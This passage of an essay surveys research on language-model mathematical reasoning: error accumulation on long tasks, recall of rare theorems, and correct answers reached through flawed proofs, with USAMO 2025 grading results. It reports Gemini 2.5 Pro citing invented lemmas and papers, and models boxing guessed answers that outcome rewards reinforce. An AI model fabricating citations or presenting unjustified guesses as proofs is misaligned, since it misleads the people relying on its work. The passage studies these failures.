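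Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested planning directly in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. Each problem lists links between numbered points, and the model must find a route from a start to a goal. Difficulty is measured by lookahead, the number of rounds of outward exploration needed before the right first step becomes clear. On an older benchmark with an average lookahead below two, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. On the new problems, with lookaheads of up to 800, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to zero. For the reasoning models, this happened at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches to choose from. The full o3 model, which they could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% when there were two branches and zero otherwise.

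They then rewrote the same problems as proofs. Each link became a statement such as "if Alyssa is A, then Alyssa is B", with invented adjectives, and the model only had to name the next step. This version was harder. At a lookahead of about 16 to 32, accuracy fell to near the level of guessing, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also found that the reasoning models had rarely run out of tokens. They then tested chains with no branches. Performance still fell on long chains when the links came in a scrambled order, but every model was nearly perfect when the links came in the order of the route. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The models could not reliably find the right link among many.

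The researchers read R1's reasoning in 20 failed attempts where it had concluded that no route existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link in the list, and in five it had missed a whole branch at the start. The later steps were consistent with the mistake and led to a wrong conclusion, a clear case of error propagation.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested reasoning models on NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs. They made a small change to one line, such as reversing an inequality or altering a quantifier, then asked the models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. Of these tests, this one is closest to mathematics, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. The models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs too, which the team attributes partly to noise in the collection.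 The test also measures checking proofs, which is a different task from writing them.

### One deliberate mistake

Researchers can study how often a model catches mistakes by planting one in a solution and letting the model continue. Failed runs alone are not enough to measure this, because the runs in which a model catches its own mistakes mostly succeed.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted errors in solutions to competition problems from MATH. They used GPT-4o-mini to write an opening step with one subtle error, then made that step the start of the studied model's own solution. In one example, the step gives each interior angle of a regular polygon as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. A quick check with a square would expose the error, since the wrong formula gives it 360-degree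 corners.

The model was Qwen3-4B. After ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it solved 41% of normal problems but only 19% of those with a flawed opening. A second version, trained partly on flawed openings, also solved 41% of normal problems, and it solved 24% of those with a flawed opening. Amjith and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn to recover, but the sample is too small to support that. Each score comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of about four points. The drop from 41% to around 20% is more informative, and it is much too big to be noise.

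Larger models are much less affected by an arithmetic error in a partial solution. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that such an error reduced accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. In one example, GPT-4o mini used the wrong value in every later calculation without pointing it out.

A right answer after a planted error does not prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations into those that carry the error through to a wrong answer, those that openly correct it, and those that reach the right answer without mentioning it. The error was openly corrected in 27% of cases. In the silent cases, the written solution contains a false line and then a correct answer that does not follow from it.

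*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that models struggle mainly with noticing errors, rather than repairing them. It covers four older, fairly small models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In support of its conclusion, adding expressions of doubt to the models' working steered them away from wrong paths. But the models still solved fewer than 40% of problems when the experimenters pointed out where the error was, so they were clearly weak at repair too.

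A model can learn to sound careful without becoming more accurate. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, the share of answers containing reflective phrases such as "wait" had risen from under 5% to about 75%, and the answers had become much longer and less accurate. To rule out other causes, Luo and colleagues used plain arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these fell by 30% while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The models had picked up the habit of reconsidering but kept making similar arithmetic mistakes. Larger models did learn to use the longer format when given more examples. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a mix of competition problems fell from 50% to 45% after 8,000 examples, then rose to 66% after 32,000.

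These experiments probably overstate how well models recover from their own errors. They test mistakes that researchers planted, whereas a model's own mistakes come from its misunderstandings, which are likely to affect its checking too.

### Measurements on newer models

Most of the models above are now old. By 2026, OpenAI had moved from o3-mini and GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet to Opus 5.5, and xAI from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6. On a leaderboard of 89 long command-line tasks run by Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, the three newer models scored between 83% and 86% on the original tasks and between 45% and 48% on Mercor's extended version. They could still fail long tasks about half of the time, although command-line work is a poor proxy for proving theorems.

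*LongCoT*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a set of 2,500 problems from mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is a graph of connected steps that takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens to work through, and leading models can do each step on its own. At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the same GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools on the 2025 AIME, a competition with shorter problems.

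A small error rate per step could explain a low score on LongCoT. If a problem had 200 steps, a model that got each one right 98.8% of the time would score about 9%, close to GPT-5.2's result. That 1.2% error rate is still more than a hundred times GPT-5's rate on the running sums, so either these steps are much harder than additions or the models lose track of the reasoning between steps.

On agent tasks, pass rates for long tasks can be lower or higher than independent errors would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would give 33%. The paper attributes this to models persisting in a mistake once they have made it. Across all ten models it tested, however, the average pass rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where independent errors would give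 34%. The strongest models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, still passed at least 79% of the longest tasks.

That agrees with the better-than-predicted success on long chains that Wan and colleagues reported in August 2026. On the chains that at least one model could solve, 77% of the failed runs did all the required work correctly and went wrong only in reporting the final answer. When each model had five attempts at each task, the share of tasks it solved at least once differed by only seven points between the best and worst of the 19 models, while the share it solved all five times differed by 44 points. Nearly all the models could do the work, and they differed mainly in how reliably they did it.

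### From puzzles to mathematics

Results on these tasks apply best to the routine parts of a solution, such as expanding a long expression, checking forty cases or carrying a running value through a recursion. The evidence for those parts is fairly encouraging. If a model makes one error in 10,000 easy steps, it completes 200 of them without a mistake 98% of the time. Slips of this kind are very unlikely to have kept the best models of late 2025 from solving a competition problem. A model that can run code can also use it for many of the routine parts.

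These results carry over much less well to the parts that make mathematics difficult. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient. They supplied the plan, every step was about equally hard, only one sequence of steps was correct, and their scoring gave no credit for repairing a mistake. Mathematicians can often prove a theorem in several ways and repair an argument halfway through, but they also have to find a proof, and most of the difficulty may lie in two or three steps out of a hundred. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish insight from execution, and say that their million-step result concerns only execution.

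The Apple puzzles show that a solution's length can be a misleading guide to its difficulty when the solver has to search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically after about four moves. Lawsen's explanation is that each Hanoi move follows mechanically from the last, while harder planning puzzles offer many choices at every turn. Shojaee and colleagues accept that River Crossing offers more choices per move, but point out that the search space of an 11-move puzzle is still tiny. They suspect that models rarely saw River Crossing puzzles beyond the smallest sizes in training, because such puzzles are scarce on the web.

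## Theorems that models have rarely seen

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on River Crossing because they rarely saw large puzzles of that kind in training. This fits a wider pattern in which language models do worse on whatever their training text seldom mentions. Premise 2 applies this to mathematics, where many advanced problems depend on theorems that rarely appear in that text.

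### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Suppose the training text states a fact $f$ a total of $n_f$ times, and the model gives the right completion a probability of $p_f$. The first stage of training then tries to make this sum small:

$$L = -\sum_f n_f \ln p_f.$$

A fact stated 10,000 times in the training text counts 10,000 times as much as a fact stated once. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it mostly stores the common facts. Common facts also appear in many wordings, so the model learns to produce them in answer to many different questions.

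Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used trivia questions to measure how a model's accuracy varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since about 40% of the documents the team checked by hand had no relevant information.

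Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any document relevant to a chosen set of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

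Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. Extending the line, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM. They also doubted that more text would help much, because facts that were rare in one large collection were usually rare in the others. Search seemed more promising to them, because when a program adds a relevant document to the model's input, the answer depends much less on what the model saw in training.

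### What larger models changed

Models now store rare facts much better than that forecast implied. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing words and asked it to continue it or to answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

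The same models often could not produce a stored fact without the passage. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When the models had to answer immediately, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

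Models probably know rare theorems less well than these results suggest. Developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training, so even its obscure pages are better covered than a lemma in a single journal article from 1983. The questions also asked for short answers such as names, whereas a theorem is only useful with all its conditions.

### The long tail in mathematics

Nearly every branch of mathematics uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, while most lemmas appear only in the paper that proved them and a few papers that cite it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which the $r$-th most common item appears with a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r^a$ for some constant $a$.

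If, for example, mathematical text contained ten million mentions of one million different theorems, and $a = 1$, the most common theorem would get about 695,000 mentions and the thousandth about 695. The less common half would average about one mention each. School competitions mostly use common theorems, while research papers also use very rare ones.

A solver who has forgotten a theorem can sometimes prove it again, whereas a forgotten fact such as Dante's birthplace can't be derived. But proving the theorem makes the derivation longer, and so more likely to contain an error. Theorems also hold only under certain conditions. A solver who recalls the conclusion without the conditions may apply it where it is false, which can be worse than not recalling the theorem at all.

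A solver who needs a theorem can fail in four ways:

- Failure to recall: the solver cannot produce the theorem, even when the problem clearly calls for it.
- Failure to recognise: the solver could state the theorem if asked, but does not see that it applies.
- Misstatement: the solver leaves out or changes one of the theorem's conditions (its hypotheses), or uses the theorem without checking that they hold.
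- Invention: the solver cites a theorem that does not exist.

Models' failure to recognise that a theorem applies resembles their trouble with the reversed Wikipedia questions. A textbook usually names a theorem and then states it, but someone writing a proof starts from a situation and has to think of the theorem. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to produce the answer to a reversed question, but could pick it from a list as easily as for a direct one. If the same is true of theorems, giving models a short list of candidates should help a great deal.

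### One missing condition

The dominated convergence theorem, a standard result in university analysis, lets a solver swap a limit and an integral. Suppose that integrable functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ on an interval approach a function $f$ at every point. Suppose also that there is a single function $g$, with a finite integral, such that $|f_n(x)| \le g(x)$ for every $n$ and every $x$. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \int f_n = \int f.$$

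A solver who forgets about $g$ is left with the false rule that the limit and the integral can be swapped whenever the functions converge at every point. The rule fails on the interval from 0 to 1 when $f_n(x) = n$ for $0 < x < 1/n$ and $f_n(x) = 0$ elsewhere.

The graph of $f_n$ is a rectangle of height $n$ and width $1/n$, so every integral equals 1. At any fixed $x > 0$, the value $f_n(x)$ is 0 as soon as $n \ge 1/x$, and at $x = 0$ it is always 0. The functions therefore approach 0 at every point, and the false rule gives

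$$1 = \lim_{n\to\infty} \int_0^1 f_n = \int_0^1 \lim_{n\to\infty} f_n = 0.$$

The real theorem does not allow this, because no suitable $g$ exists. Between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$, $g$ would have to be at least $n$. That stretch has length $\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$, so

$$\int_0^1 g \;\ge\; \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \cdot \frac{1}{n(n+1)} = \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \cdots = \infty.$$

The same omission does no harm if $f_n(x) = x^n$. These functions approach 0 everywhere except at $x = 1$, and a single point does not affect an integral. Their integrals, $1/(n+1)$, also approach 0. The constant function $g = 1$ meets the condition, whether or not the solver mentions it. Most textbook exercises probably involve functions this well behaved, so a solver who never checks the condition will usually get the right answer.

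Almost any current model would recall the same theorem, but recognising that it applies is harder when a problem asks for the derivative of an integral with respect to a parameter. Such a problem doesn't mention a sequence of functions, but a derivative is a limit, and the theorem is a standard way to justify moving that limit inside the integral. A model might also invent a theorem, such as one that lets the limit and the integral change places whenever all the integrals stay below some fixed number. This sounds like a real lemma, but the rectangles are a counterexample.

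### An invented lemma at the olympiad

Gemini 2.5 Pro invented theorems when Petrov and colleagues tested it on the 2025 USAMO. In Problem 6, $m$ cupcakes stand in a circle, and $n$ people each give every cupcake a score. Each person can split the circle into $n$ groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each totalling at least 1 by that person's scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be handed out so that everyone receives a total of at least 1 by their own scores. In all four of its attempts, the model cited works that the graders could not find.

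One solution relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma", which it presented as a known result in fair division, citing a numbered lemma in one paper and a numbered theorem in another. The lemma was the olympiad problem without the condition that each group consist of neighbouring cupcakes. This version is false, and specialists have known of counterexamples with three or more people since 2014. The proof therefore fails regardless of the citations.

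Petrov and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited invented theorems mostly on problems it could not solve. They suspect that the habit comes from training with internet access, and that the model writes a convincing citation when it cannot search. If so, an invented theorem is more a sign that the model has no proof than that it has read too little.

### Wide knowledge, unreliable detail

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from a review by Epoch AI. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 records of o3-mini-high (OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting) reasoning about FrontierMath problems, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. All the mathematicians found the model extremely knowledgeable. They gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results on about two-thirds of the records, and it was generally decent at this even on problems deliberately written to hide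 the techniques they needed.

One of the mathematicians wrote that general knowledge and understanding of the question were "not the bottlenecks here." This fits the group's main criticism, which was that the model lacked creativity and depth of understanding. One of them compared it to a keen graduate student who can name many results but cannot apply them in a new way.

The same review also found that about 75% of the records contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One reviewer noted that the model often recalled the name of a formula but left a placeholder for details it could not remember. So o3-mini-high was good at recalling that a relevant theorem existed but much worse at reproducing it exactly. OpenAI ran the test and supplied only some of the records. The model also dates from early 2025.

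Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, also found that missing theorems caused few of the errors. They used 30 problems from the Missouri Collegiate Mathematics Competition, which researchers had rarely, if ever, used to test models. DeepSeek-V3 solved 83% of the problems with correct reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% and GPT-4o-mini 23%. Misused or misstated facts and theorems made up only about 10% of each model's errors, although DeepSeek-V3 made too few errors for its percentage to mean much. Because the problems were uncommon but needed common theorems, they are a useful check on whether models depend on memorised solutions but weak evidence about rare theorems.

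### Finding the theorem that a research proof needs

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Re²Math*. They looked for steps in published proofs that rely on a result from another paper, and hid the proof from that step onwards. The model saw the setting, the theorem to be proved and up to five of the preceding passages. It could send a query to Google Scholar, look at up to 20 results and open one paper. It then had to return a theorem from that paper that would justify the hidden step.

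Any suitable theorem counted, whether or not the original paper had cited it. A model judged whether the chosen paper supported the statement and whether the statement was enough for the proof. The table gives the results for five of the seven models on 200 gaps.

| Model | No statement that the paper supports | Real statement that does not justify the step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
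| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 38% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 26.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The first column of results also includes cases in which the model gave no usable answer, so it is not a rate of invention. The second column is closer to a rate of misstatement. More than nine in ten of the statements that Grok 4 took from a real source did not fit the proof. In one example from algebraic geometry, the statement that models found was true but needed extra conditions that the proof had not established. Using it would be the same mistake as applying dominated convergence without a suitable $g$.

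Lyu and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving each model the paper that the original authors had cited, when it could be obtained. The best score rose only to 12.7%, with Claude Opus 4.5 filling 9 of 71 gaps. The sample is small, but even with the right paper, the models mostly failed to pick out a theorem that filled the gap.

The models also had trouble recognising what kind of theorem a step needed. Before searching, each model described the result it was looking for, and Kimi K2 Thinking did so correctly for 43.5% of the gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 for 24% and GPT-5.2 for only 5.5%. A correct description was not enough, since Kimi succeeded on only 3.5% of the gaps. Sometimes the search engine was at fault. One gap needed a property of Steinberg groups, a kind of algebraic structure, that the original authors had taken from a 1983 paper. Even a query that closely described the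 group and the property found no usable source.

The 7% probably understates what current research agents could do, since they can search many times and read many papers. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test. But the scores may be slightly too high, because in one success that Lyu and colleagues describe in detail, the source that five models chose has the same title as the paper the gap came from.

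### Supplying the theorem

If models mostly fail because they lack theorems, supplying the theorems should help. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) tested this in a formal system for logic with three axioms and one rule of inference. On 30 textbook problems, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting proved about 23% unaided. Success rates rose for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants when they received a list of useful theorems that another program had discovered in the same system.

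For example, GPT-5 failed to prove $A \to (\neg A \to B)$, which means that if $A$ is both true and false then anything follows. It succeeded when it had two lemmas from the list, one of which was $\neg A \to (A \to B)$. That lemma is the same statement with the two conditions swapped, and GPT-5 would surely recognise it as true. It helped because it replaced several steps in an awkward system with one. Supplying lemmas can therefore help a model that already knows they are true, by shortening its derivation.

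Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran a larger experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and revised its work up to 32 times. When given a search tool, it could also look for useful theorems along the way in Mathlib, the main library of theorems already proved in Lean. The last column gives the range across four versions of search.

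| Set of problems | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 graduate algebra problems | 47 | 70–75 |
| 50 research-level results from Mathlib | 23 | 39–41 |
| 30 basic olympiad problems | 16 | 18–21 |
| 30 advanced olympiad problems | 8 | 9–10 |

Search helped most in graduate algebra, as premise 2 would predict, because the subject depends on a large stock of specialised theorems, while olympiad problems mostly call for clever use of standard ones. But some of the gain came from finding theorems in the Lean library. To use a theorem in Lean, a model needs its exact name and form there, which it may not know even if it could state the theorem in ordinary language. Even with search, at least 25 of the 100 algebra problems remained unsolved.

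*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied folklore lemmas, which are small facts that mathematicians use without comment and that Mathlib often lacks. If nobody has written a lemma down, a model cannot find it by searching and has to prove it, so a single step becomes a long derivation. The theorems that models have rarely seen therefore include facts that are too obvious to publish as well as facts that are too specialised to be widely known.

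Liu and colleagues used language models to propose such lemmas and collected 4,028 of them as a test. No model proved more than about 19%, although the models together proved 37%. These figures understate the models' ability for two reasons. The team found that 22% of a sample of the unproved statements were unsound, which suggests that about one in seven of all the statements cannot be proved. The team also ran GPT-5.1 only with its reasoning off or set to low.

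### Which failures remain

Without search, current models seldom fail to recall theorems that appear in textbooks and encyclopedias, especially if they can reason before answering. They probably still fail to recall many lemmas that appear in only a few papers. No test here measures this directly in the newest models, but the difference in recall between popular and rare Wikipedia facts suggests it. Search helps most with this kind of failure.

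Search helps less when a model fails to recognise which theorem it needs, because it has to describe the theorem before it can look for it. The model can get around this by trying many searches, though this takes time. The gains in Lean suggest that repeated searching works well in a library organised for the purpose, but the published literature is much larger and less orderly.

Invented theorems should be the easiest failure to catch. A model with search can look up its own citations, and Lean rejects any proof that uses a theorem it cannot find. Lean also rejects a proof that applies a theorem without one of its conditions, because the proof has to show that every condition holds. An informal proof can skip that step, even if the model has opened the cited paper. Misstated theorems are therefore the failure most likely to survive in informal proofs by models with search. They are also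 hard to notice, since a theorem with a missing condition often still leads to the right answer.

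## Correct answers reached through flawed solutions

A flawed solution can reach the right answer by using a theorem without one of its conditions, or through other errors. Researchers call such solutions false positives, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer accepts them. The published share of right answers that are false positives ranges from under one in ten to all of them, depending on the model, the problems and how strict the marker is.

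### Ways to be right without a proof

The simplest way is to work out a few cases, spot a pattern and state it as a rule, as in the example of the odd numbers. Another is to try a short list of candidates and keep the one that fits. *Brains vs. Bytes* illustrates this with a problem that asks for every function $f$ on the real numbers such that

$$f(x^2-y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y).$$

The model tests simple forms, finds that $f(x)=kx$ works for any constant $k$, and gives that as its answer. The answer is right, and checking it takes one line, since both sides equal $k(x^2-y^2)$. But the model has not shown that no other function works, which is the hard part of the problem.

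The missing argument is short. Setting $x=y=0$ gives $f(0)=0$, and setting only $y=0$ gives $f(x^2)=xf(x)$. The equation then becomes $f(x^2-y^2)=f(x^2)-f(y^2)$, from which it follows that $f(-b)=-f(b)$ and that $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$ for all $a,b\ge 0$. Now write $f((x+1)^2)$ in two ways, for $x \ge 0$:

$$(x+1)\big(f(x)+f(1)\big) = f\big((x+1)^2\big) = xf(x)+2f(x)+f(1).$$

Cancelling leaves $f(x)=xf(1)$, so every solution has the form $kx$.

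Other false positives contain real mistakes. Someone solving $7-2x=1$ might write $-2x=6$ instead of $-2x=-6$, then divide by 2 instead of $-2$, and get the correct $x=3$. An invalid method can also work by coincidence, as when crossing out the sixes in $\frac{16}{64}$ gives the correct $\frac14$.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the correct answers that Qwen3-4B, a small model, reached through flawed reasoning after training with an outcome reward. In one case, the model found $x=-5$ instead of $x=5$, but the question asked for $|x|$, so the answer was still correct. Other solutions relied on a numerical coincidence or on an operation whose conditions the model never checked. In an example of the "miracle steps" of the title, the model wrote several confused or invalid lines and then gave the correct value, $x=1003$, without justification.

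*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives similar examples. Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME problem correctly without showing any intermediate calculation. Another solution gave $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$ as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, and still ended with the right answer.

A model may also remember the answer. *MathArena* compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. The 2024 questions had been online for much longer, so the models had probably seen some of them in training.

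### USAMO 2025 Problem 5

The fifth problem of the 2025 USAMO shows how far apart an answer and its proof can be. It asks which whole numbers $k\ge 1$ make the expression

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}$$

a whole number for every $n\ge 1$. The numbers $\binom{n}{0},\dots,\binom{n}{n}$ form row $n$ of Pascal's triangle. So the task is to raise each number in the row to the power $k$, add the results and divide by $n+1$.

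Row 2 is $1, 2, 1$, which gives $(2+2^k)/3$. The powers of 2 leave remainders $2, 1, 2, 1$ and so on when divided by 3, so $2+2^k$ is a multiple of 3 exactly when $k$ is even, which rules out every odd $k$.

It doesn't rule out any even $k$, and neither do the next few rows. For $k=2$, the first five rows give 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. For $k=4$, the first four give 1, 6, 41 and 362. After these few minutes of arithmetic, anyone will guess that the answer is "all even $k$", which is correct.

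The real problem is to prove that every even $k$ works for every $n$, and small cases give little hint of how to do it. Let $N=n+1$, and suppose that $p^e$ is a power of a prime that divides $N$. It is enough to show that $p^e$ always divides the sum. Each number in the row is a product of fractions:

$$\binom{N-1}{i}=\prod_{j=1}^{i}\frac{N-j}{j}.$$

If $p$ does not divide $j$, the fraction behaves like $-1$ in arithmetic modulo $p^e$, because $N$ behaves like 0. If $j=pm$, the fraction equals $\frac{N/p-m}{m}$, and the fractions of this kind multiply to a number from a shorter row. Therefore

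$$\binom{N-1}{i}\equiv \pm\binom{N/p-1}{\lfloor i/p\rfloor} \pmod{p^e}.$$

An even power removes the sign. Each number in the shorter row turns up $p$ times, so

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{i}^k \equiv p\sum_{j=0}^{N/p-1}\binom{N/p-1}{j}^k \pmod{p^e}.$$

The sum on the right is the same problem for $N/p$, which is divisible by $p^{e-1}$. Repeating the argument shows that $p^{e-1}$ divides that sum, and the extra factor $p$ completes the proof. For $n=7$, the row is $1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1$. Modulo 8, these numbers are $1,-1,-3,3,3,-3,-1,1$, which is row 3 with each entry written twice and some signs changed.

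When Petrov and colleagues gave this problem to eleven models, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. In one attempt, QwQ found that the answer was all even numbers, then concluded that it had to be a single integer and put "2" in its answer box. QwQ earned no points in any attempt, and a benchmark that checks only final answers would also have marked this attempt wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 instead made an arithmetic error. For $k=4$ and $n=7$ it calculated the sum as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, and concluded that $k=4$ fails. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8. Row 7 consists of four pairs of equal numbers, so the sum must be even, and the odd last digit was enough to show that the calculation was wrong.

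The doubling pattern for regions of a circle fails at the sixth point, but small cases can support a false rule for much longer. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39. At $n=40$ it gives $40\cdot 41+41=41^2$, which is not prime. A solver who concluded "always prime" from the first forty values would be wrong, despite having far more evidence than most people would collect for "all even $k$".

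Guessing probably works better in competitions than in research, because competition setters like problems with tidy answers, but it still fails sometimes. Problem 3 of the same exam asks which player has a winning strategy in a game between Alice and Bob, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Most of the models argued that Bob wins, but the correct answer is Alice.

### Why an outcome reward treats luck and proof alike

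Suppose a model attempts Problem 5 twice during training. One attempt contains the full proof, while the other checks five rows and says "all even $k$". An outcome reward gives each of them 1. In the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R_{\text{out}}(x,y)\,\nabla \ln p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla \ln p(y\mid x)$ is the change that makes attempt $y$ more likely. Training therefore reinforces the guess and the proof alike.

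Over many rounds of training, the method a model comes to favor depends on which one succeeds more often. Suppose a model guesses on a share $a$ of its attempts and tries a full derivation on the rest, and that guesses are right with probability $g$ and derivations with probability $d$. If each round weights the two methods by their success rates, it multiplies the odds of guessing, $a/(1-a)$, by $g/d$. With $g=0.8$ and $d=0.5$, a model that starts by guessing half of the time would guess 91% of the time after five rounds.

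With $g=0.2$ and $d=0.5$, the same training would almost eliminate guessing. Outcome rewards therefore teach sound methods when the answers are hard to guess, and developers can choose such problems. The danger is with problems that have guessable answers and long proofs. As in the earlier calculation with an arrangement of size 12, producing an answer can take far fewer steps than justifying it, and an outcome reward gives no credit for the extra steps.

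Several behaviors of the 2025 models fit this explanation. Petrov and colleagues found that many models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro once boxed an entire proof. They attribute this to training in which the reward depends on a boxed answer. *Brains vs. Bytes* suggests that outcome rewards also explain why models invent facts. But neither study compared models that differed only in their reward, so the link is plausible but not established. OpenAI and Google have also not published enough about their training to show how much it relied on outcome rewards.

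Flawed solutions can also spread from one model to the next through training data. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 56 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection used to train models. Of the 52 solutions with a right answer, 22 (about 42%) had flawed reasoning. The paper's text gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but its table shows that this is the share with sound reasoning.

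### Eleven models and six proofs

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release, so the models already available could not have been trained on them. They asked each model for four solutions to each of the six problems, 264 in all. In the prompt, they told the models that human judges would grade the proofs, that important steps should not be skipped, and that stating the result would not be enough.

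The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best total, 12.6 points out of 42. It came out after the contest, as did o3 and o4-mini, which scored 9.1 and 8.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, the best result for a model released before the contest. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, which is under 5%. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks, an attempt by Grok 3 at Problem 1.

The same models had done very well on competitions that grade only final answers. This table compares their scores on the 2025 AIME, from *MathArena*, with their USAMO totals as percentages.

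| Model | AIME 2025, answers only | USAMO 2025, full proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92% | 19% |
| o3 | 89% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January version) | 70% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 66% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 4% |

Flawed reasoning behind right answers can explain only part of the gap, because the USAMO is also a much harder exam. Even its selected contestants had a median score of 15 out of 42, or 36%, in 2025. Only two of the six problems have an answer that a solver could guess, and the other four state what to prove. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models could rarely write olympiad proofs, but only indirect evidence about how often their right answers on other tests were lucky.

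o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same AIME score, but Gemini's USAMO score was more than ten times as high. For these models, the ability to find answers was a poor guide to the ability to write proofs.

The judges noted the first error in each failed solution and put it in one of four classes:

- Logic: a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved a statement for one index and then used it for all of them.
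- Assumption: an unproved or false claim on which later steps relied. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took for granted that a certain point lay outside a circle, which is false.
- Creativity: a strategy that could not work, such as trying to prove that Bob wins the game in Problem 3.
- Algebra and arithmetic: a serious miscalculation, like DeepSeek-R1's sum for $k=4$.

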